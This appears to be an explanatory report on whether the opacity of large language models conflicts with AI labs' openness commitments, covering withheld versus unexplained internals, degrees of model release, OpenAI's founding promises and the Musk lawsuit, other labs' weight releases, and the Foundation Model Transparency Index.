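# Does the opacity of AI models conflict with the openness commitments of AI labs?

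## What do "open", "transparent" and "interpretable" mean for an AI model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Several of the companies and research groups that make them, usually called AI labs, have promised to be open. Yet most of the strongest models run only on computers their makers control, so the public cannot inspect them, and even the makers cannot fully explain how the models work. People call a model "opaque" for either reason. These two kinds of opacity have different causes and remedies, and only the lack of public access is a lab's choice.

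### What training produces

An ordinary program consists of instructions that a programmer wrote. The makers of a language model instead write an architecture, which is a plan of the calculations the model will carry out, with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. California's law on frontier AI, in the copy hosted by the legal database CounselStack, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts.

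Each unit in the network takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. With inputs of 3 and 1 and weights of 0.8 and −0.5, the total is 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.9. The unit usually then makes a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes on the result, which is called an activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, but the model computes new activations for every input. Each layer of units passes its activations to the next, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible next word.

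Training sets the weights. The model begins with random ones and predicts the next word in a passage that a person has already written. The training program then scores the error, typically as −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. A probability of 0.1 costs 2.30 and a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69. Calculus shows how the error would change if each weight moved a little, and the program moves every weight a small step the other way:

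new weight = old weight − *η* × (∂error / ∂weight)

Here *η* is the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text, and nobody ever chooses the value of a particular weight. The journalist Mathew Ingram quotes Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying, "We didn't go in there and set the knobs."

A model's internals are its architecture, weights and activations. A person can have all of them and still not understand how the model works. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they take up at least 810 gigabytes of memory at their original precision. Reading them all would reveal almost nothing about why the model answers as it does, partly because there are so many and partly because they have no labels. Nearly all of them take part in calculating every word,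 so a reader cannot look up the one that holds a given fact or rule, and each weight's contribution depends on activations that many other weights have shaped. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) attributes the difficulty to recursion, since each layer works on the results of the layer before, and adds that people can handle only about seven things at once.

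Anyone with the weights can still repeat every step of the calculation exactly. But neither they nor the lab has a shorter account that a person can follow, for instance that the model first recalled a country's capital and then translated its name. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Researchers can recover parts of such an account by tracing patterns of activations, but they cannot yet describe a whole model this way.

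### Withheld and unexplained internals

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the standard analysis of this opacity, Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources. The first is deliberate secrecy, by which a company or institution protects itself. The second is readers' lack of technical skill, since reading and writing code are specialist skills. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning, which adjusts many numbers at once to reduce an error, and the way people reason. Burrell illustrated the mismatch with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would describe a digit by its bars and loops, but the network does not divide the task that way, and an expert who examines its weights finds no such parts.

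The reader's lack of skill matters least for a question about the conduct of AI labs, because education or a hired expert can make up for it, and the labs already employ some of the most skilled readers. The other two sources of opacity, secrecy and mismatch, correspond to withheld and unexplained internals. Withheld internals are those that a developer has but does not publish. Unexplained internals are those whose workings nobody, including the developer, can yet describe in terms a person can follow. Rudin makes nearly the same distinction by defining a "black box" as a function that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend.

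The two often coincide, which is why people confuse them, but either can occur alone. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its maker keeps the formula secret, but developed it from experts and surveys rather than machine learning. Rudin concludes from the documentation that people could interpret COMPAS if they were allowed to see it.

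Credit scoring is a cleaner case because one agency has recently moved from secrecy to publication. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a review of complaints by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv). For years it kept its scoring formula secret. One woman, who at first failed to get a car loan because of an incorrect SCHUFA report, sued for a fuller account of her score. Germany's highest civil court rejected her claim in January 2014, according to the data protection authority LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2014). The law firm Hunton explains that, under the ruling, a credit agency must tell people what personal data it holds and which factors it considers, but may keep secret the formula that weighs them. SCHUFA defended the secrecy on grounds of competition and as a way to stop people from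 manipulating their scores, the banking journal Kreditwesen reported in 2018. The weightings at issue in the lawsuit were secret, but SCHUFA had them and could have disclosed them.

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA replaced its old score with a new one that uses twelve criteria instead of some 250 data points, according to the bank BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. SCHUFA explains that each criterion earns points, which add up to a total between 100 and 999. The rules are specific enough for anyone to apply. Under SCHUFA's *Age of the oldest credit card*, for example, a person with no credit card gets 24 points, one whose first card is less than six months old gets none, and one who has held a card for fifteen years gets 81. Somebody taking out a first card can therefore work out beforehand that they will lose 24 points on that criterion.

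Setting these two scorecards beside two language models gives a grid.

| | **Explained** | **Unexplained** |
|---|---|---|
| **Withheld** | SCHUFA's score before March 2026: the agency had a formula and kept it secret | A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4: outsiders cannot see the weights, and OpenAI cannot fully say how they produce an answer |
| **Published** | SCHUFA's score since March 2026: anyone can add up the points | An open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1 405B: anyone can download the weights, and nobody can fully say how they produce an answer |

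Outsiders can use a closed model only through an app or a programming interface, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Publishing a system moves it from the top row to the bottom row, but moving it from right to left takes research or a simpler system. SCHUFA made both moves at once by simplifying its score so that it could publish a version people could follow. Rudin recommends the same approach for courtrooms and cites a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences that matched the accuracy of COMPAS on data from one Florida county. Nobody has found a similarly small set of rules that can write an essay or a computer program, so the makers of language models do not have this option.

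The "explained" column covers only how a model works, not whether it works well or fairly. After the new score came in, vzbv examined accounts from people who had sought advice between March and May 2026. Some could not tell why their rating had dropped, and others understood a criterion but thought it absurd. One asked what an apartment had to do with finances. The federation chose striking cases, so they don't show how common such complaints are. They do show that a person can know how a score is calculated without knowing why moving house should predict an unpaid bill.

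A plausible story about a model can also fail to explain it. A common technique is to train a second, simpler model to imitate the first one's outputs, then study the simpler one. Rudin objects that the simpler model may reach similar outputs in a different way. For example, the news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. This is a reason to define interpretability as the degree to which people can explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that are simple by design, but researchers who study language models also use "interpretability" for attempts to make sense of a complicated model after training.

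### Degrees of release

The grid's rows simplify real practice, because a developer can publish some parts of a system and withhold others. Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged release options on a six-level scale and placed well-known systems on it by how their developers first released them.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
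| Gradual or staged | Successive versions, with time between them to study harms | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or app to type into | Midjourney |
| Programming interface (API) | Queries from their own software, sometimes with limited retraining | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, to run and alter on their own machines | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

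Staged release is a schedule for publishing a model. OpenAI published four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, and the model ended up downloadable. The developer can lose control of the schedule. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after twelve days.

The closer a system is to the open end of Solaiman's scale, the more easily outsiders can audit it and do research on it, but the harder it is for the developer to control what people do with it. Solaiman also found that, among language models released from 2018 to 2022, those with fewer than six billion weights tended towards the open end, while the more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed.

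Models available only through a hosted service or an API count as closed here, since neither gives outsiders the weights. Models whose weights can be downloaded are open-weight. Even open-weight models can be hard to use in practice. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity, even with the weights rounded to half their original precision. Many academic researchers could download the model but not run it. A closed model in a free app reaches far more people, though they can only put questions to it.

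"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". In software, it means that anyone may read, change and share the code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, published one for AI in 2024. It requires that people be free, without asking permission, to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

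The data requirement is the contested part. A developer that cannot lawfully or properly share its training data, as with medical records, may describe the data in full instead of publishing it. The Open Source Initiative defends this in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* by arguing that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its data. That is true of someone who adapts a model to a new task, but the argument is less persuasive for someone who wants to know where a model's behaviour came from, because a description of the data is then a poor substitute for the data itself. Even with this concession, the standard excludes most famous "open" models. Slides from the OSPO Alliance's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2025) list BLOOM and OLMo among the systems that qualify, and Llama, Mixtral and IBM's Granite among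 those that do not.

### Three properties that come apart

In this report, openness means public access to the model itself, or at least to its weights. Transparency means public access to information about the model and the company that makes it. Meta's Llama models are open but not very transparent, since anyone can download the weights but Meta has not disclosed where the training data came from. A lab can also keep its weights private and publish a long system card, which is a report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose, including information of this kind. SCHUFA's old score had limited transparency of this kind, since the agency had to tell people which facts counted but not how much.

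A model can be interpretable without being open or transparent. COMPAS, if Rudin has read its documentation correctly, is an interpretable model that the public cannot see. A lab can also study the internals of a model it keeps closed, as Anthropic does with Claude.

Openness affects who can study a model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) asked which kinds of research each type of model allows. They judged closed models insufficient for research into a model's internal mechanisms, because outsiders see only the text the model produces. They judged open-weight models only sometimes sufficient, because some questions also require the training data or code.

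BLOOM meets even those demands. More than a thousand researchers built it in public, released its weights and code, and described its data. Outsiders can examine every weight and record every activation as the model generates a sentence. But to find out why it produced one word rather than another, they would still have to do the same slow interpretation work that Anthropic's researchers do on Claude.

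## What have AI labs promised about openness?

Whether a lab has broken a promise of openness depends on what it promised, and labs have meant different things by "open". OpenAI's record is the longest and the most disputed. Its founders put "open" in the company's name and wrote open-sourcing into a legal document. Within a month, two of them agreed in private that the lab should become less open as AI advanced. Ten years later, the company defended itself in court against one of the two, who accused it of abandoning its founding terms.

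### OpenAI's founding documents

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 in a blog post by Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director (OpenAI, 2015). They described it as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, with no need to earn a return. They promised that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share its patents, "if any", with the world.

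The promise to share patents has no exceptions, but a company that keeps a method secret has no patent on it to share. The promise about research is limited, since an organisation can encourage its staff to publish and still hold back particular papers. The post doesn't mention releasing trained models, and it appeared more than two years before OpenAI's first GPT language model.

Three days before the announcement, the founders had filed a certificate of incorporation in Delaware, which created the corporation and set its purpose. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) quotes the certificate as saying that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". A statement of purpose in a charity's certificate has more legal weight than a blog post, because the people who run the charity have a duty to pursue that purpose. But "seek" requires only an effort, and "when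 applicable" doesn't specify who decides when open-sourcing applies, or by what test.

The firmest wording comes from OpenAI's 2016 application to the US Internal Revenue Service for recognition as a tax-exempt charity. The Associated Press obtained the application, and ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI called regularly sharing its research with the public "central to the mission". OpenAI said it would release results on its website and share its software under open-source licences, and that it had no plans to develop commercial products.

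These statements are not qualified by words like "seek" or "when applicable". But OpenAI did not promise to share all of its software, and an application of this kind describes what a charity plans to do. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises non-profits, told the Associated Press that a charity may change its plans later if it reports the change on its annual tax returns, and that OpenAI had done so.

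### What the founders told each other

The founders were more guarded in their emails from the beginning. When Altman proposed the lab to Musk in June 2015, he expected "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source and which to keep back. In a November email that year, published by OpenAI (2024), he planned to require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity.

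The most quoted exchange took place on 2 January 2016. Someone whose name is redacted in the court records had written to Musk to argue that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous, and Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, since an unscrupulous group might use published work to build an unsafe system. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, "but it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

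OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in March 2024 to show that Musk had understood the plan. The exchange is good evidence of that, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI had told anyone else. OpenAI's announcement, made three weeks before the exchange, did not hint that publication might be temporary, and Musk had told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people. Sutskever also had recruitment in mind. Just after the short passage OpenAI quoted, he added in parentheses that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

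Brockman sent Musk a more careful version in March 2016, when *Wired* was checking facts for an article. He wrote that OpenAI thought it best to give away its research for now, but that in the longer term it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Either way, he wrote, OpenAI would give away all the benefits of its research. Musk replied, "Sounds good." The emails and the tax application are consistent if the founders saw publication as their current method and shared benefits as their lasting aim. But someone who read only the application would have had little reason to suspect that the sharing of research was temporary.

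### The Charter and the 2026 principles

OpenAI made the qualification public in its 2018 Charter. It committed to "providing public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, by which it meant highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. At the time, these public goods included publishing most of its AI research. But OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

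OpenAI's Charter forecast that the lab would publish less of its research over time, so it did not promise to go on publishing everything. It gave safety as a reason for publishing less, but not commercial advantage. In 2023, OpenAI cited both safety and the competitive landscape when it declined to describe how it had built GPT-4. The Charter also said that OpenAI would share more of its safety research as it shared less of its other work, a promise that still applies if all of a lab's models are closed.

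*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The first three are largely about giving people access to AI and a share in what it produces. Altman wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible" by building products and more computing capacity. He does not promise to publish research or model weights. He mentions weights once, recalling that OpenAI was nervous about releasing those of GPT-2, a worry he now calls misplaced.

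Under the principle of adaptability, Altman promises that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". This is more definite than anything in the founding post, because outsiders can check it whenever the principles change. They could check it immediately by comparing the new principles with the Charter. Desmarais (2026) did so in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what's changing* and found that the new text omits one of the Charter's best-known pledges, to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Altman's post neither mentions the pledge nor explains its absence. OpenAI could answer that the Charter still applies alongside the new principles, but Altman does not say so in the post.

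### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023. On 29 February 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court. He alleged that he had made a "Founding Agreement" with Altman and Brockman that OpenAI would be a non-profit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity, and that it would be open-source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations". Under the agreement he described, OpenAI could withhold a model for safety reasons but not for profit.

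Musk offered the certificate of incorporation and a series of emails as evidence of the agreement. In one of the emails, from June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and Musk replied "Agree on all". That email supports Musk only in part, because it left undecided which work the lab would open-source.

Musk said OpenAI honoured the agreement for years. It published the weights of GPT-2. It licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft in 2020, but described the model's internals and training data in a paper detailed enough for others to build something similar. Musk dated the breach to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its architecture, hardware, training method or the amount of computation used to train it. He asked the court to order OpenAI to keep making its research and technology available to the public.

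OpenAI denied that there was any agreement to breach. "There is no founding agreement, or any agreement at all with Musk," its lawyers wrote, according to The Star's *OpenAI calls Musk’s claims incoherent in court filing* (2024). In its public reply, OpenAI argued that Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The lawyers' denial concerns contract law, but a company can tell the public that it will seek to open-source its technology without having a contract with a donor. The public reply is about AGI and doesn't address the weaker models that OpenAI was already keeping closed.

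Musk withdrew the state case in June 2024 and sued again in federal court that August. By the time OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, his main claim was breach of charitable trust. This claim is based on the principle that a recipient must use a donation for the particular charitable purpose it was given for. OpenAI replied that there was no such trust for Musk to enforce, that nobody had made him a false statement on which he could sue, and that he had missed the legal deadline.

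Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to a jury in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that she found the evidence unclear, but noted Musk's claim that he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a non-profit. She described these purposes as consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission. The most damaging document she cited, a private note Brockman wrote in 2017, concerned only the non-profit condition. He wrote that he could not say the founders were committed to the non-profit, and that saying so would be a lie if they switched to a for-profit company three months later.

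Open-sourcing remained the smaller part of the case at trial. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors in his opening statement that there was no record of a promise to Musk to "open-source everything", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is probably right, but a promise to open-source "everything" is easy to deny, and the certificate did contain a promise to seek to open-source something. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo relied on that promise in his closing argument, saying that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to open-source their technology as the founding charter required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

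By then the sentence was no longer in force. KTVU's *Live updates* from the closing arguments report Altman's account that OpenAI publicly amended the certificate in 2022 to remove the words about open source, so as not to speed up its competitors. Another OpenAI lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked why Musk had launched his own AI company as a for-profit if he really believed that AGI belonged in an open-source non-profit.

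On 18 May 2026, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits and did not rule on the allegations themselves. Musk said he would appeal.

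So no court has ruled on whether OpenAI promised to open-source its technology or broke such a promise. The finding on timing does not settle the matter indirectly either. The cut-off dates for the three counts ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jurors decided that any harm to Musk had come before those dates. All three dates precede the release of GPT-4, which Musk had originally called the breach of the open-source term.

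In October 2025, when OpenAI was restructuring its for-profit arm, the California Attorney General (2025) signed an agreement with the company. It records that the non-profit will keep control of the new company, and that the attorney general has primary responsibility for making charities comply with their trusts and articles of incorporation. The attorney general, as well as a donor like Musk, could therefore enforce OpenAI's stated purpose, but that purpose has not included open-sourcing since the amendment.

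### OpenAI's return to open weights

In January 2025 Altman wrote on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but that not all of his colleagues agreed and it was not their highest priority. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone may use, alter and sell them under the Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI did not publish the training data or the full training code, so the models do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. That October it added gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions adapted to sort content according to a written policy.

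Two days after releasing the open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger model, without publishing its weights. The gpt-oss release shows that OpenAI still publishes some weights, but neither that release nor the 2026 principles commit the company to publishing the weights of its best models.

### Meta and xAI

Meta made the fullest public case for releasing weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside Llama 3.1 405B. He argued that developers want to adapt models to their own needs, keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on a single supplier. He also acknowledged that giving models away cost Meta less than it would cost a company like OpenAI, because Meta's business was not selling access to them.

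The essay stated a commitment to open-source AI, but Zuckerberg had already said in an interview that April that Meta would stop releasing models if their abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. The releases were also less open than the essay's title suggested, because Meta's licence restricts what some users may do with Llama.

Zuckerberg became more cautious about open source in 2025. Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models in April and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, without releasing it. In a letter on "personal superintelligence" that July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, as a closed model, and said only that it hoped to open-source later versions. Although Meta had kept its right to do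 this, a developer who chose Llama because of the 2024 essay might still feel misled, since Zuckerberg had presented open source as a long-term strategy and offered freedom from closed suppliers as a reason to build on it.

Musk's own company, xAI, has made narrower promises that are easier to check. In March 2024, less than two weeks after suing OpenAI, Musk announced that xAI would open-source its model Grok that week. Within days it published the weights and architecture of Grok-1 under the Apache licence, but not the training data. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk called its best model of the previous year, under a more restrictive licence. He said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. In effect, xAI releases old models once newer ones have replaced them, which gives researchers something to study but keeps its best model closed at any given time.

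xAI asked a court to block a California law that requires AI developers to disclose what went into training their models, and lost in the district court. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has urged the appeals court to uphold that decision.

### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Ai2

Google DeepMind's openness has rested more on custom than on promises. Google researchers invented the Transformer, the architecture behind OpenAI's GPT models, and described it in a public paper. In its 2018 AI principles, Google said that it would "responsibly share AI knowledge", including by publishing research. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had since tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The word "responsibly" gives Google wide discretion, so the embargo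 does not clearly breach that commitment. Google publishes the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models, but not those of Gemini, its main family.

Unlike OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic never promised open weights, and it has not released any version of Claude for download. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, it explained that it shares safety research but generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to releasing key information about how it evaluates and deploys its models, leaving out sensitive details. It is therefore fairer to judge the company by whether its reports contain what the policy promises than to accuse it of hypocrisy for keeping Claude closed, although Anthropic itself decides which details are sensitive.

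The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, has gone furthest in practice. When it released its language model OLMo in February 2024, it published the weights, the training data, the code for training and testing, and copies of the model saved during training. It did much the same with Olmo 3 in November 2025. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Ai2 has shown that full release is possible for a lab funded by grants and donations, but it has not had to decide whether to give away a product worth billions of dollars.

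### Four kinds of promise

These commitments fall into four kinds, and a lab can keep one while breaking another.

| Promise | Who made it | How binding the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| Publish research | OpenAI in 2015 and 2016; Google in 2018 | Loose. OpenAI "encouraged" publication and told the tax authority what it planned, then forecast in 2018 that it would publish less. Google kept its discretion with "responsibly". |
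| Release models | OpenAI, for "technology", in its certificate; Meta; xAI | Mixed. The certificate had legal force but vague terms. Zuckerberg reserved the right to stop. Musk named particular models and dates, in posts with no evident legal force. |
| Share benefits | OpenAI, in the 2016 emails, the Charter and the 2026 principles | Firm in tone, since the Charter says "commit", but with no measure of success. |
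| Account for conduct | Anthropic in its scaling policy; OpenAI in 2026 | Fairly firm. Both companies say they "will" report, but each decides how much detail to give. |

Only the promise to release models concerns openness. Publishing research and accounting for conduct are matters of transparency, and a lab can share benefits without being open or transparent. When OpenAI defended its record in 2024, it pointed to real benefits that came from closed models. Hundreds of millions of people used its free service, and Icelanders were using GPT-4 to help preserve their language.

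The promise to share benefits is also the hardest to check. If OpenAI raised its prices tenfold, it could argue that the money would pay for research that would eventually benefit everyone. By contrast, anyone can check whether xAI has published Grok 3, or whether a new Claude model came with a report on its safety tests.

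## How do transparency indexes and laws define what developers should disclose?

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to account for what they do, but each decides how much detail to give. Researchers and lawmakers have written standards that apply to many developers. The best-known research standard is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs with colleagues at other universities. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, such as GPT, Claude or Llama. The main legal standards come from the European Union, California and New York. These standards all define transparency as disclosing information, but none requires a developer to publish a model's weights or explain how they produce an answer.

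### How the index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the third edition, published in December 2025, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company polices that use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines each indicator and provides notes on what earns the point and a sample answer.

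The scoring notes are often strict. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists all 100 indicators alongside OpenAI's answers about its model o3. To earn the point for data size, a developer must give a figure, such as 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the system prompt point, the developer must publish the full text of the prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot). OpenAI wrote that its data processing included "rigorous filtering" and got no point, because that phrase doesn't identify the methods.

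On some indicators, such as those covering whistleblower protection and the protection of outside researchers from lawsuits, a developer that says it has no policy gets the same point as one that describes its policy. A developer can therefore score high by telling the public a lot about its conduct, even if that conduct is poor.

For the 2025 edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies and asked each to write a report on its flagship model. Seven agreed, and the researchers wrote reports on six more, including Anthropic and xAI, using company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. They also built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to search for the same information. On average, the agent found extra material on 13 indicators per company and missed material on eight that the human searchers had found. It also returned irrelevant results, so the researchers checked each finding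 themselves.

Two researchers then scored every company on every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to send a first response, and many then contested their scores by email or in meetings. On average, a company clarified or updated its answers on about 19 indicators and gained nearly ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Letting companies contest their scores corrects the researchers' mistakes and can draw out new information, but it also favors companies that put more staff time into their answers.

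### How to read the scores

The table shows each company's total out of 100.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Weights of its flagship model in 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Open | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Closed | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Open | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Closed | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Closed | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Closed | Company |
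| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Closed | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Open | Index team |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Open | Company |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Open | Index team |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Closed | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | Closed | Index team |
| xAI | – | 14 | Closed | Index team |

The index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rounds the 2025 score to 41 and reports a fall of 17 points. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) gives the 2025 score as 40. The 2025 edition was still the latest at the end of July 2026.

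The 17-point fall exaggerates how much individual companies changed. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by only about six points, from 55.3 to 49.2. Most of the rest of the fall comes from changes in the list of companies. The four companies scored for the first time in 2025 averaged 21.5.

The test also changed in 2025, when 55 of its 100 indicators were new, 36 were revised and nine stayed the same. Several became stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in earlier editions with a general description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically targeted in the later stages of training. A company could therefore publish the same information as the year before and get a lower score.

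The rise in 2024 is also partly due to a change in method. The researchers used only information that was already public in 2023, but in 2024 they asked companies for reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

Comparing a company's answers to the same question in two years gives better evidence than the average does, and it shows that some companies became less transparent on specific points. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. Meta described the behaviours it restricted in Llama 2, but Wan and colleagues found no similar disclosure for Llama 4, for which Meta did not publish a technical report.

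Comparisons within 2025 also need care, because companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the others averaged 25. An insider can supply facts that no search would find, such as how many people work on each part of a model. But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To separate these explanations, the researchers looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights or a change log. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of those six points, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the gap in overall scores, which suggests that much of the difference comes from who wrote the report. Anthropic's 46 is therefore high for a company that didn't write its own report, although its staff responded at length to the draft.

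EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own models and data, criticised the index's whole approach in 2023. It argued that machine learning researchers call a model transparent when its developer releases the data, the model and the evaluation procedures, but that a developer who did all this could score as low as 30. It also objected that the index treated a model, which can be a finished research product, like a commercial service with customers and usage policies.

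The 2023 results partly support the complaint. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained further to follow instructions, full marks for methods, basic facts about the model and access, but no marks for risks or measures to reduce them. The 2025 edition put still more weight on corporate conduct by adding indicators on organisation charts, whistleblowers and government contracts. That makes sense for an index of companies, since someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI needs to know about more than a model's architecture. But outsiders may still be able to inspect a model whose developer scores low. DeepSeek scored only 32, although anyone can download the weights of the model it was scored on.

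### Open weights and transparency scores

The five developers with open-weight flagship models scored an average of 50 in 2025, while the eight with closed models averaged 35. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness correlates with transparency but does not guarantee it.

The correlation depends heavily on IBM. Without it, the average for open developers falls to 39, only four points above the average for closed developers. Among the open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more widely known, averaged 30. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 with a closed model.

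A developer's type of customer may affect its score more than whether it releases its model's weights. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know about the training data and safety tests. Someone who uses a free chatbot has less use for these details and less power to demand them. This explanation fits the top three, but Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored 39.

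Like Meta, some other open developers say little about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### What the index covers inside a model

Only a few of the 100 indicators concern a model's internals. One covers basic properties, including the number of weights and the general architecture. Another requires a description of the architecture detailed enough for an outsider to build it. OpenAI earned neither point for o3. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI also scored zero on the group of four indicators that includes these two.

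A developer earns one point for releasing its model's weights for free and the same credit for describing how it protects its weights from theft. Five companies earned the point for open weights, and eight earned the one for theft prevention.

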